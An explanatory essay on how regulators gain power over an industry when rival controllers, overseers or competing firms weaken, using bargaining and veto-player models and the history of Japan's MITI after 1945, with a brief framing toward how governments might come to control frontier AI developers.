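# When a regulator's rivals are weakened: how state agencies gain control of a sector, and what it means for frontier AI developers

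## What it means for a regulator to gain power over a sector

State agencies tend to gain control over an industry when the bodies that could check or compete with them disappear or weaken. The standard example, from political economy, is Japan after its surrender in 1945. The American-led occupation abolished the army and broke up the large conglomerates but left the economic ministries in place, and those ministries then steered the country's industrial recovery.

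The claim that ministries grow stronger when their rivals weaken is hard to judge without knowing exactly who lost strength and how to tell that the ministries gained power. Statutes are an unreliable measure, because an agency can have many and still have no influence, while an industry may do what an agency asks without any statute requiring it.

### The parties around a regulated sector

The regulator is the state body with authority to set or enforce rules for a sector. The term also covers ministries that steer an industry without formal rules, as Japan's often did. The regulated firms are the companies in that sector. Rival controllers are other bodies that can direct, protect or fund the same firms, such as an army that buys from them, a second agency that claims authority over them, or a private certifier their customers trust. Overseers are bodies that must consent to the regulator's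 actions or can overturn them, such as a legislature, a president or a court.

A rival controller matters because firms can turn to it. Economists use the term "outside option" for what a party gets if it refuses a deal. A shipyard that can live on navy orders has a good outside option when the trade ministry makes demands. An overseer matters because it can stop the regulator directly, whatever the firms do. One body may well play both roles. Under the constitution that Japan adopted in 1890, the political parties, the military, the bureaucracy, the leading industrialists and groups close to the emperor all competed for power, according to *America's Role in Nation-Building*, a study of American occupations. For a trade ministry official under that system, almost all of the other groups were rivals or overseers.

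### Autonomy, and how it differs from power over firms

Agency autonomy is an agency's ability to act on its own preferences without politicians, courts or organised interests overruling it. Political scientists have used the term in two different ways. According to Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon's *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, most of the formal work treats autonomy as discretion that politicians have delegated. Politicians give the agency a task, and its autonomy is the range of policies that they will not or cannot overturn afterwards. If a legislature orders an agency to set a "safe" limit on a pollutant and would accept any figure between two and five, the agency's autonomy is that range.

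The other sense rests on reputation. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) defines an agency as autonomous when politicians and organised interests defer to it even though they would prefer something else. They defer because the agency has a reputation for doing what nobody else can do, and because its supporters come from groups with little else in common. The book's opening example is Gifford Pinchot of the US Department of Agriculture, a forester who in 1905 persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves to his department from the Department of the Interior. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House, had denounced the plan on the floor two years earlier. Pinchot overcame his opposition with a publicity campaign and a coalition that included women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers' organisations. Once he had the forests, he charged loggers, miners and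 ranchers fees that Congress had not anticipated in the 1905 act.

In this story, a rival lost control of a sector because Pinchot's bureau was already strong. A rival's fall can therefore result from an agency's rise as well as cause it, and any test of the claim about Japan has to distinguish the two.

Caughey and colleagues criticise both senses. Equating autonomy with delegated discretion ignores an agency's role in writing its own mandate, a role Pinchot had. Carpenter's definition requires a difference in preferences, so an agency that persuaded everyone to agree with it would no longer count as autonomous. Caughey and colleagues instead define an autonomous agency as one that forms its goals independently and has the capacity to carry them out. Capacity requires money, staff and a mandate, but it also depends on outsiders' ability to prevent, reverse or punish the agency's actions.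 A legislature can prevent a programme by refusing to fund it. It can reverse a regulation by passing a statute that overturns it, although the regulation may be in force until then. It can punish an agency with budget cuts or lost jobs, and the threat alone can be so effective that the legislature never has to carry it out.

A regulator has power over a sector to the extent that firms do what it wants. This differs from autonomy, which concerns who can stop the agency, and an agency can have a good deal of power over firms with little autonomy. Caughey and colleagues cite Schneider's research on national officials in Mexico and Brazil, whose closeness to the president shielded them from pressure from society but left them with no strength of their own against the president. If a ruler uses a ministry to force an industry to obey, the ministry's power over the firms may grow while its autonomy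 stays the same.

### Capture

Independence from politicians can also make a regulator dependent on the industry. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated firms' interests rather than the public's. The usual American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator. The political scientist Wilson notes in *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* that the board restricted the entry of new airlines and kept fares above the market rate.

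People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that demonstrating it requires an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong, and a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry. It also requires evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a rule profits large firms is not enough. They think the airline board comes closest among American cases, but doubt that anyone has fully met the last requirement even there.

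In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulator. Olney wrote that the commission could be made useful to the railroads, since it satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected. Olney's description is still a useful warning that an agency can have formal authority over an entire industry and change very little of what that industry does.

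### Jurisdiction, chokepoints and administrative guidance

An agency's jurisdiction is the firms and matters over which it has authority. The jurisdiction of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) extended from bicycle racing to electricity rates (Johnson, 1982, *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*).

A chokepoint is a resource or permission that firms need and that one body can withhold. Foreign currency was one in postwar Japan, where the state restricted imports by controlling the allocation of currency to pay for them. A company that wanted to buy machinery from abroad needed an allocation from the state. Credit, chips and approval to sell a product can also be chokepoints.

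Administrative guidance is a request by a ministry that is not legally binding but carries weight because the ministry has power over other things the firm needs. Japanese Law Translation's *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) defines it as guidance, recommendations, advice or other acts by which an administrative body seeks action or inaction from particular persons, within the scope of its duties, without exercising public authority over them. *Administrative Guidance in Japan (Gyosei-Shido)* gives the example of the Minister of Posts and Telecommunications asking television stations to restrict broadcasting after midnight to save energy. No statute empowered him to ask, and the stations had no duty to comply, yet all of them usually went off the air between midnight and two in the morning. They may have complied partly because the same ministry issued broadcasting licences.

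### Four events that go by the name of "weakened competitors"

To say that an agency gained because its competitors weakened can describe any of these:

- A rival controller falls. The army that used to place orders with the steel mills no longer exists, and the mills now deal with the trade ministry alone.
- An overseer falls. A president closes the legislature, or the courts lose the power to annul an agency's decisions.
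- The regulated firms become weak as a group. After a war or a crash, every company in the sector is short of money and wants something from the state.
- Some of the firms fall and one survives, with the market largely to itself.

These events often happen together, though they can have different or even opposite effects on a regulator. In Japan, the occupation removed a rival controller by abolishing the army and weakened the firms as a group by breaking up the conglomerates, so it is unclear from this case alone which change increased the regulator's power. The breakup was also incomplete. Dower (1995) finds in *The Useful War* that many of the conglomerates' main enterprises kept close formal and semi-formal ties to one another after the holding companies were gone.

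When only a few firms survive in a sector, they may come to like their regulator. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist W. Kip Viscusi on American limits for cotton dust in the workplace. Large firms that had paid to comply no longer pressed for changes, and Viscusi presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss want more evidence than he gave, since inertia or public support could also explain why a rule lasts. But if Viscusi was right, the large firms stopped pressing for changes because they shared the regulator's interest in keeping the rule, so their silence is little evidence of the regulator's strength.

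### Signs that an agency has gained power

Outsiders can observe five signs that a regulator has gained power over a sector, though some are more informative than others: new legal authority, more staff and budget, exclusive jurisdiction, control of a chokepoint, and firms that obey it against their own interest.

New legal authority is the easiest sign of a regulator's growing power to find, and among the easiest to overrate. In the late nineteenth century the US Department of the Interior held the public lands and, after a law of 1879, distributed billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans. Carpenter nonetheless ranks it as perhaps the most politically feeble agency in American government before the New Deal of the 1930s. On pensions it did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted. A law of 1902 then gave it more than $100 million to spend at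 its discretion on developing dry western land. Within about a decade its reclamation service had wasted the money, and Congress put all the projects under outside review.

Staff and budget are similarly misleading measures of power. Wilson shows that federal civilian employment in the United States rose from 4,837 to 36,672 between 1816 and 1861, but 86 percent of the increase was in the postal service, whose new workers sorted and carried mail. Wilson thought the Post Office had too little power, because Congress, local communities and interest groups would not let it run itself efficiently. Carpenter describes a more powerful Post Office between the 1870s and the First World War, when its officials pushed through laws against pornography and lotteries and set up savings banks and a parcel service over private opposition. The two are looking partly at different decades, but a reader could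 not settle their disagreement from headcount alone. It is better to ask what the new staff do, since hiring inspectors and investigators is stronger evidence of a gain in power than hiring clerks. Caughey and colleagues also suggest looking at how much of its budget request an agency gets.

Exclusive jurisdiction means that no other body has authority over the same firms or the same questions. Carpenter holds that an agency's autonomy will not be stable if politicians can easily find a compelling alternative to its plans, and Caughey and colleagues accordingly count the other organisations with overlapping missions. MITI is a strong case on this measure. Dower notes that it combined authority over industry and trade to a degree not reached even under the wartime militarists. But when a rival controller vanishes, the surviving agency's jurisdiction becomes more exclusive almost by definition.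 Treating that alone as proof that the agency gained power would assume the claim being tested, so some other sign is also needed.

Control of a chokepoint is better evidence of power, because firms cannot wait it out. That control depends on whether the agency can refuse a particular firm without another body's consent, and whether the firm can get the same thing elsewhere. For example, an import licence is hardly a chokepoint if a second ministry will also issue it.

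The most convincing sign that a regulator has power over a sector is that firms obey it against their own interests, but this is also the hardest sign to establish. If a sector is calm, it is hard to tell whether firms are obeying the regulator or the regulator just wants what they already do. Caughey and colleagues describe the same difficulty with agencies and their overseers, since an agency that is never reversed could be either completely independent or completely obedient. Their remedy is to look for open clashes and see who gives way. By this standard, the Japanese television stations are a doubtful example, because the hours after midnight may have earned them little. Pinchot's fees are a better example, because they cost loggers, miners and ranchers money, and Congress did little about them despite loud protests from politicians friendly to those industries.

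Timing matters for all five. If the signs were already there before the rival or the overseer fell, its fall cannot explain them.

### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks on a computer with limited supervision. Governments want control over these companies for reasons that sometimes conflict. A model that is useful to an army or a laboratory can also help someone break into computer networks, and officials worry both about falling behind other countries and about systems that act outside their operators' control. That control might be exercised by a commerce ministry, a defence department, an intelligence service, a competition or consumer-protection authority, a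 new specialised agency, a state government within a federation, or private auditors. Any of them could gain power over developers by controlling access to chips or electricity, or permission to release a model where the law requires it. Which body controls each of these in 2026 is still politically disputed.

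## Why losing a rival can strengthen or weaken a regulator

Writers on the French monarchy described an administration that grew as older powers around it declined. *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, an early English translation of Tocqueville's *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), argues that France owed its centralised administration to its kings and not, as people commonly said, to the Revolution.

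### The king's agents and the old authorities

By the eighteenth century the King's Council proposed most laws, fixed the taxes and could annul the judgments of ordinary courts. It had a single agent in each province, the intendant. He was typically a young man of modest birth from outside the province, and the government could dismiss him at will. Nobles still held the title and honours of provincial governor, but they no longer had any power. John Law, who had briefly run the royal finances, remarked that thirty intendants governed the kingdom.

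In Tocqueville's account, the intendants gained their tasks in several ways. Relief of the rural poor is the best example of a gain from a rival's decline. Feudal lords once had a duty to help the destitute on their land, but when they lost their power they considered themselves free of that duty. No local body took it up, and the Council began sending money for the intendants to distribute. Local officials still collected the *taille*, an old tax, but the intendant had taken over the assessment, and the collectors either became his subordinates or stopped taking part in it. The lords had never controlled the militia or the newer taxes, so the central government ran them from the start.

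Poor relief, then, is the only case in which the rival clearly withdrew before the administration arrived. The one task the centre did not want was the care of the by-roads. It left this to the old local authorities, which by then did very little, and the by-roads became impassable. A rival's decline creates a vacancy, but another body will fill it only if it wants the work and is able to do it.

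In *On Power* (1945), the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel drew something close to a general law from this history. He argued that central government is expansionist by nature and allies itself with the common people to fight the aristocracy, which stands between it and the population. The intendants fit this well because, as officials of modest birth, they had no following of their own and owed their position to the king.

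In his preface to the English edition, the historian D. W. Brogan says that the *parlements*, the old French law courts, had become selfish and largely parasitic before they fell, and so helped to destroy themselves. He adds that the French accepted Louis XIV's rule partly because civil war had exhausted them. If disorder both discredits the old bodies and makes people want a strong state, it may cause the state's growth and its rivals' decline without either causing the other.

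The king also lost in many cases. Humanum Review's *The Scientific Law of Power* cites Magna Carta, which English barons forced on their king, to show that either side can win the struggle in Jouvenel's own account. According to Law & Liberty's *Restraining Leviathan*, at least half of *On Power* concerns the rise of the French state, which is a narrow base for a law about all governments.

The political scientist Joel Migdal, in *Strong Societies and Weak States* (1988), made a more careful claim about countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many of their governments had large bureaucracies but little control, because landlords, chiefs and local bosses decided who got land, credit, jobs and protection. Officials posted to the provinces usually came to terms with these strongmen. Migdal argued that a strong state could emerge only after a massive dislocation, such as a war or revolution,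 had broken the strongmen's hold. Even then, he argued, it needed other favourable conditions, among them skilful leaders and a bureaucracy independent enough to serve the state's purposes instead of the strongmen's. Without these conditions, new strongmen could replace the old ones.

In the United States of the 1830s, the weakening of other institutions led to more administration but hardly to a more powerful agency. President Andrew Jackson's officials believed that communities, professions and businesses no longer kept people honest, so they relied instead on inspections, strict bookkeeping and divided duties. Wilson describes how Amos Kendall, Jackson's Postmaster General, gave the Treasury the power to audit his accounts and got Congress to require that postal revenue go to the Treasury. Almost every decision also had to pass through Kendall's office. His less able successors could not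 keep up, and the department came to run on habit and local custom.

### Why agencies want a territory to themselves

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), quoted by Caughey and colleagues, the economist Anthony Downs argued that a bureau survives only while it can show some group with influence over its resources that its services are worth having. Officials therefore have reason to care about rivals, because a second bureau with similar services gives that group an alternative. Downs described bureaus as having territories. Each bureau dominates some matters, has a little influence over others, and shares with its neighbours a no man's land where nobody dominates. Officials spend a good deal of effort on the borders because a small loss there can lead to larger ones.

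In a later book, *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson thought that agency heads often care more about undisputed jurisdiction than about a larger budget. They therefore look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to perform theirs, and distrust joint ventures. They also turn work down. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of narcotics enforcement, where bribery could have damaged its reputation.

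This conflicts with the economist William Niskanen's theory that officials try to maximise their bureau's budget, which implies that they would accept nearly any territory offered to them. Wilson had doubted such theories in his earlier essay because they give little weight to an agency's tasks or to the political system around it. Wilson's strongest counterexample is the US Army, which shrank from over eight million men to about half a million after the Second World War. Politicians decided its size, and the generals accepted the decision. Similarly, an agency whose rival has just fallen might not be allowed to take over the rival's work, or might not want to.

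### Bargaining with a firm that has lost its patron

A numerical example makes it easier to see how a regulator's loss of a rival affects firms. Suppose a steelmaker wants to import a rolling mill and a ministry controls the permit. An agreement between them is worth 100 in total. The firm takes its share as profit, and the ministry takes its share as concessions from the firm, such as lower prices or a plant in a poor region. Under a standard rule from bargaining theory, due to the mathematician John Nash, each side first receives its outside option, which is what it would get without an agreement, and the two split the remainder evenly.

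While the army is its patron, the steelmaker can earn 60 from military orders without the permit, and the ministry gets nothing without a deal. That leaves 40 of the 100 to divide equally, so the firm ends up with 80 and the ministry with 20. Then the government abolishes the army, and the firm can earn only 10 without the permit. That leaves 90 to divide, so the firm ends up with 55 and the ministry with 45. The ministry's share has more than doubled, although it has no new law, staff or budget.

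If *V* is the value of the deal, *f* the firm's outside option and *r* the regulator's, the regulator receives (*V* − *f* + *r*) / 2. The ministry therefore gains 25 when the firm's outside option falls by 50.

The formula also shows that the ministry might not gain. Military demand may have been much of the reason for building the mill. If the deal is worth only 50 without the army, the ministry's larger share comes to 20, the same as before. If the deal is worth less than 50, the ministry is worse off than it was with the army.

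The regulator may have depended on the army too. Suppose the army's support gave the ministry an outside option of 30, so that it received 35 while the firm could still earn 60 elsewhere. If the army disappears and the ministry's option falls to 0 but the firm's falls only to 50, the ministry's share drops from 35 to 25. Losing a rival helps the regulator only if it lowers the firm's outside option by more than the regulator's own. And if a foreign buyer replaces the army's orders, the firm's option goes back to 60, which restores the original split.

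The even split also depends on when a party can receive its alternative. The economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that an alternative available during the talks affects the split differently from one available only by leaving them. A steelmaker that sells to the army while it argues with the ministry can hold out, and the formula applies. If it has to abandon the permit for good before it can take the army's orders, those orders only set a minimum on what it will accept. Without the orders, two equally patient parties would settle at 50 each, so orders worth 60 to the firm raise its share to 60 and leave the ministry with 40. Abolishing the army then raises the ministry's share from 40 to 50, a much smaller gain than under the formula. If the orders were worth only 40 to the firm, losing them would not change the split.

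A second civilian agency can be a rival in the same way, but the effect of closing it depends on whether the firm needed a permit from one agency or both. If a firm with no outside option needs a permit from only one, it can make the agencies compete until each asks for almost nothing. If one then closes, the other can bargain for 50. If the firm needs permits from both, an even three-way split gives each agency about 33, and closing one raises the other's share to 50. The remaining agency gains in both cases, but it gains far more when either agency could have issued the permit.

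This assumes that both sides know what the deal is worth, can trade concessions in any amount and will keep their promises. It also assumes that the ministry has something to withhold. If the steelmaker can import its mill without a permit, the two have nothing to bargain over. Losing the army then leaves the firm worse off but gives it no more reason to do what the ministry wants.

### Overseers who disagree with one another

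An overseer can stop the agency directly, so removing one needs a separate analysis. *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?* (Hammond and Knott, 1996) models an agency that several institutions can overrule only by acting together. *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process* (Kim, 2005), a dissertation that Hammond supervised, works through the logic with policy options arranged along a single line.

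Suppose policy runs from 0, no regulation, to 10, the strictest possible. The president's preferred policy is 3, the House of Representatives' is 5 and the Senate's is 8. Each prefers whichever policy is closer to its own, and all three must agree to replace the agency's decision with a new law.

Suppose the agency chooses 1. The president prefers anything between 1 and 5 to that choice, since 5 is as far from 3 as 1 is. The House prefers anything between 1 and 9, and the Senate prefers anything stricter than 1. All three prefer any policy between 1 and 5, so they can agree to overrule the agency. If the agency instead chooses 6, they can't agree to overrule it, because a laxer policy would be worse for the Senate and a stricter one would be worse for the president and the House. Any change from a policy between 3 and 8 would likewise be worse for at least one of the three. Hammond and Knott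 measure the agency's autonomy by the size of this range. An agency that wants 7 can choose it, but one that wants 10 will choose 8, the strictest policy that won't be overruled.

If the Senate disappears, an agency at 7 has less freedom, even though it has one fewer overseer. The president and the House both prefer anything between 3 and 7 to 7 itself, so they can agree to move policy down. Only policies from 3 to 5 are now safe from being overturned.

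| Overseers that remain | Policies the agency can hold |
|---|---|
| President, House and Senate | 3 to 8 |
| President and Senate | 3 to 8 |
| President and House | 3 to 5 |
| House and Senate | 5 to 8 |
| President alone | 3 only |
| None | 0 to 10 |

Removing the House has no effect because its preferred policy lies between the other two. Similarly, according to Kim, adding an overseer widens the range only if its preferences lie outside those of the existing overseers. The bottom two rows matter most for countries where a ruler has closed the legislature. Each removal narrows the range or leaves it unchanged, until only one overseer is left and the agency must do exactly what that overseer wants. If the last overseer is removed too, the agency can do anything.

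A narrower range does not hurt every agency. An agency that wants policy at 4 could set it there before the Senate disappeared and still can afterwards. Replacing an overseer can matter as much as removing one. If a new president prefers 9, the range becomes 5 to 9, and the agency that wants 4 must move to 5, although it has as many overseers as before.

Kim tested the idea on inspections and penalties by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplace safety in the United States. The level of enforcement moved in the same direction as politicians' preferences, while how much freedom officials used in enforcement depended on how far apart the politicians were. These results support the model, although Kim had to infer freedom from the variation in officials' choices, and the study covers a single field in one political system. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*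 uses similar reasoning to explain the independence of bureaucracies and courts more generally.

Hammond and Knott's model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and it leaves out the agency's superior information because including it would have required simplifying other parts of the model. It also leaves out several powers that overseers have. Caughey and colleagues object that in most models of this type politicians can only accept or overturn a decision, when in reality they can also delay it, amend it or punish the agency. A president who can dismiss the agency's head does not need the Senate's consent to get a different policy. The agency may then have little of the freedom shown in the table, even when all three overseers are present and disagree.

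The model also assumes the agency already has wide legal discretion, but politicians' disagreements may affect how much the next law gives it. Kim reports that David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran expect conflict between a president and Congress to produce more detailed laws, which leave an agency less discretion. John Huber and Charles Shipan expect such conflict to leave it more discretion. If Epstein and O'Halloran are right, an agency whose overseers disagree can use its existing powers more safely but is less likely to be given broad new ones.

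### Firms that bid against each other

When several firms want something that only one can have, the regulator can profit from their rivalry. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied this in 1986 using a model they called a menu auction. Each bidder offers an official a payment for each decision the official might make, and the official chooses whichever one leaves him best off, payments included. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman applied the idea to tariffs in *Protection for Sale* (1994), where industries offer political contributions and the government weighs them against public welfare.

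In the simplest case, two firms compete for one licence. Firm A values it at 100 and firm B at 90. B will offer up to 90, so A has to offer slightly more, and the regulator collects about 90. A's offer could be a bribe, an auction fee, or a promise to serve remote villages at a loss.

If B then goes bankrupt, A can offer 1, and a regulator with no other use for the licence will accept, so its income from the licence collapses. Grossman and Helpman's model has a similar result. When only one industry is organised to lobby, that industry keeps the entire gain from its deal with the government, and the government ends up no better off than if it had received no contributions.

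This result depends on A naming the price. If the regulator can name it instead, and A believes that a refusal would be final, the regulator can ask for almost 100, more than it got with two bidders. If the two sides bargain as the steelmaker and the ministry did, and neither has an outside option, the regulator gets 50. If the regulator has another use for the licence that is worth 30 to it, the price will not fall below 30. A third firm that values the licence at 80 would keep the price near 80, even if that firm has not yet entered the market, provided the regulator can admit it.

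A surviving firm may also become too important to refuse. If A runs the only remaining railway, withholding its licence would stop the trains, and the public would blame the regulator. Suppose that failing to agree would leave the regulator 40 worse off. Its outside option is −40, and its share under the bargaining formula falls from 50 to 30. B's failure has hurt the regulator by removing a bidder and by making its threats less believable.

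Having two firms does not guarantee competition either. A could pay B to stay out of the bidding, and if the regulator has two licences to award, neither firm needs to outbid the other. A shock that weakens every firm, unlike one that removes a competitor, leaves the regulator with two firms to set against each other, but both have less to spend. If both lose half their value, A will pay up to 50 and B up to 45, so the regulator collects about 45.

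### Policy as a result of pressure

In the bargaining and oversight models, the regulator has its own aims, such as a plant in a poor region or a strict limit on pollution. Three well-known papers by Chicago economists instead explain regulation mainly by what organised groups want and how hard they push for it.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. As Kim summarises the argument, firms profit when competition is restricted, for example by a licensing requirement. Because there are few firms and each expects to gain a great deal, it is worth their while to organise. Officials want votes or wealth, and the firms can supply campaign contributions and well-paid jobs. Consumers may lose more in total, but each loses too little to fight the regulation.

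Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) allows consumers some influence. In his model, officials maximise votes and have to keep a broad coalition together, so neither producers nor consumers get everything they want. If an industry charges the full monopoly price, its profits are at their peak, so a small price cut barely reduces them but benefits every customer. An official who wants votes will therefore set the price somewhat lower. Peltzman also expected officials to tend to protect producers in a slump and consumers in a boom.

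Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) treats policy as the result of a contest in which groups spend money and effort to apply pressure. A group's success depends on its pressure relative to everyone else's. When regulation benefits one group, the others usually lose more than that group gains. This waste limits how much a group can win, because as it grows, the losers have more reason to resist and the winners have less to fight for.

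In these theories, if steelmakers lose their military patron, pressure on their behalf falls and policy moves toward the car makers and builders who buy steel. The ministry may look powerful because it now refuses the steelmakers' requests, but it is responding to their customers. In Becker's theory, a war that weakens every group equally leaves relative pressure unchanged, and so policy stays the same. In the bargaining model, the ministry would gain from the same war if the war left firms with worse alternatives. In Peltzman's theory, officials would probably protect a ruined industry rather than exploit its weakness.

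Wilson took a middle position in 1980. According to Kim, he expected that when a rule imposed costs on a few firms to benefit a large public, the firms would organise against it and few others would actively support it. Such a rule would pass only if someone mobilised public opinion. A shock that weakens the firms should make that easier, and the person who does it could well be an official.

The evidence weighs against the strict version of Stigler's theory. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, suspect that fully captured regulators are rare, if they exist at all. A favourite example of capture is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Many scholars assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep competitors out, but Moss and a co-author found essentially no evidence of it, and listeners and radio manufacturers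 had also supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter also cite research on mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that political appointees had a measurable effect on enforcement beyond the industry's influence. Industry pressure plainly matters, but it doesn't explain everything agencies do.

Pressure from industry can also grow when a second regulator disappears. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in 1999 that dividing an industry among several regulators makes collusion harder, because each regulator has only part of the information and the firm must win over more than one of them. On that view, a regulator that loses its rival gains sole authority over the firms but becomes easier for them to corrupt. The political scientist Nolan McCarty doubts that this holds in complicated industries such as finance. Regulators there may favour firms because they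 rely on the firms' advice to understand the business, and Moss and Carpenter suggest that splitting up the few experts could make that dependence worse. Whether merging agencies helps the regulator would then depend on whether its main weakness was corruption or a lack of expertise.

### What one should see in real cases

The models agree on less than the original claim about Japan would suggest. They do lead to expectations that the history of real agencies could contradict:

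1. The agency must survive the shock that brings down its rival, with its staff, records and legal powers largely intact. Bednar (2025) found that American agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, and that presidents struggled to carry out their plans through such agencies even when they had significant control over them. An agency in ruins should gain little from anyone else's collapse.

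2. It must hold a chokepoint. Firms that have lost a patron but can still get money, materials and permissions elsewhere should be poorer without being more obedient.

3. When a rival controller falls, the firms that relied on it most should concede most to the regulator. If firms that never dealt with the army give way just as much as its main suppliers, something other than the army's fall is responsible. The regulator's gains should also shrink once firms find new buyers, lenders or protectors.

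4. Losing an overseer should make the agency freer only if nobody who can overrule it remains. As long as one strong overseer is left, the agency may gain power over firms, but should have no more autonomy and possibly less.

5. When one firm outlives its competitors, the regulator should lose power over it, unless the regulator can set terms by itself or bring in another firm.

6. If the whole sector is weak, the regulator should get a larger share of what remains, though it may spend much of its effort on rescuing firms. Rescue on the firms' own terms would favour Peltzman's account. Aid that comes with conditions the firms dislike would favour the bargaining model.

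7. If policy is only a result of pressure, it should shift toward whichever organised groups are still strong. An agency that carries out a plan of its own, against the wishes of those groups, would be evidence that it has gained power for itself.

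## Japan after 1945: the ministry that outlived its rivals

The claim that an agency gains power when its rivals are weakened rests largely on the history of one Japanese ministry. In 1940 the Ministry of Commerce and Industry was one of several bodies that influenced what Japanese factories made. By the end of the American-led occupation in 1952, it had been renamed MITI, and most of the other bodies had disappeared or lost power. Historians disagree about how much of MITI's power came from the decline of its rivals, and some doubt that its controls achieved anything.

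### Control of industry before the surrender

The army and navy influenced industry mainly as customers. The *zaibatsu*, family-owned conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, had long dominated Japanese business, but in the 1930s military orders built up a newer group of conglomerates that depended more on those orders. One of these included Nissan and Hitachi. According to Dower, the ten largest conglomerates, old and new, held 15 percent of the country's paid-in capital in 1937 and more than 35 percent by the end of the war. The war therefore strengthened the biggest firms as well as the state.

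The civilian officials who planned the war economy never fully controlled the companies. The government set up "control associations" to regulate each industry, but company executives headed the two that covered motor vehicles, and business struggled throughout the war to keep some economic regulation in private hands. In 1943, two years before the surrender, the government turned the commerce ministry into a Ministry of Munitions. The commerce officials also gained responsibility for electricity and aircraft production, which had belonged to the Ministry of Communications.

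The Home Ministry ran the police, supervised regional government and mediated disputes between other ministries. People called it "the government within the government", although its standing had begun to decline in the 1930s.

### What the Americans abolished and what they kept

General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, dissolved the Japanese armed forces within months. The army and navy ministries closed on 1 December 1945, and successor bodies with new names demobilised their men. A new constitution renounced war, and Japan had no army until 1950, when the Korean War led the Americans to ask for a National Police Reserve of up to 75,000 men. For nearly five years, no Japanese general could compete with the civilian ministries for steel or protect a factory from them.

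The occupation also dissolved the holding companies at the top of the conglomerates, spread the shares among more owners and introduced an antimonopoly law. Some of its officials wanted to go much further. *The Good Occupation* (Miwa and Ramseyer 2005) describes attempts to liquidate more than 500 of the largest companies, and to demolish more than 500 of the biggest factories or ship them abroad as reparations. Washington stopped these plans only after several years, and until then large companies had good reason to want allies in the government.

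The Home Ministry lasted until 1947. American officials pressed hard for its abolition, and officials in competing Japanese agencies supported them because they hoped to take over its influence in the regions. Its fall was therefore partly the work of its domestic rivals, and not only the result of an outside shock.

The Americans kept the economic ministries because they had few people who knew both the language and the technical work of government, and because ruling through existing ministries required fewer troops. According to *America's Role in Nation-Building*, the staff of MacArthur's civil headquarters peaked at about 3,500 in 1948, and only about a quarter of them worked actively on the reforms. In the first months, the Americans issued broad written orders and left Japanese officials to work out the details. American staff then reviewed each proposal, so the officials who drafted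 it had several chances to influence the outcome.

### The purge

On 4 January 1946 the headquarters ordered the government to remove "undesirable personnel" from public office. The order covered seven categories, including war criminals, career officers and extreme nationalists, according to the National Diet Library's *Purge of Undesirables from Public Office*. The purge eventually removed about 210,000 people.

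| Group | People removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Military officers | more than 167,000 | 80 percent |
| Politicians | 34,892 | 16.5 percent |
| Civil servants | 1,809 | less than 1 percent |
| Business | fewer than 1,600 | less than 1 percent |

The business figure is Dower's and covers people from some 400 companies. The other figures are from *America's Role in Nation-Building*. The order judged people by the positions they had held, regardless of what they had done in them. Civil servants were responsible for carrying it out, which may help explain why so few of them lost their jobs.

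Politicians in charge of the ministries had no such protection. The occupation extended the purge to local government and the media in January 1947, and in May it purged the Finance Minister, Ishibashi, who had run a business magazine before the war. He had expected the magazine's liberal and pacifist record to save him, according to the National Diet Library's *Economic Reconstruction*. The Americans could therefore dismiss a minister at will while leaving his ministry as it was. Until the occupation ended, economic officials could influence the Americans but not defy them.

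The purge left the commerce ministry with its experience intact. Until the mid-1970s, all of MITI's top officials had started out in the bureaucracy before the surrender. Evidence that the bureaucracy also grew is weaker. According to a reader's summary of Johnson's 1982 book, it grew by 84 percent in three years, but the summary gives neither a starting year nor a headcount. The figure could easily include workers who had nothing to do with directing industry, since the communications service alone employed about 400,000 people in 1946. According to the same summary, staff were cut from 13,000 to 3,000 around the time the commerce ministry became MITI. If that is right, the ministry acquired its main powers over industry while losing more than three-quarters of its staff.

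### Coal, steel and the planning board

*Post War Recovery 1945 1949* (Ohno, 2024) reports that two-thirds of Japan's machinery had survived the bombing, but in 1945 it stood idle for lack of energy and raw materials. Output fell to about 20 percent of its wartime peak. A steel mill needed coal far more than capital or customers, so the officials who allocated coal could decide whether it operated.

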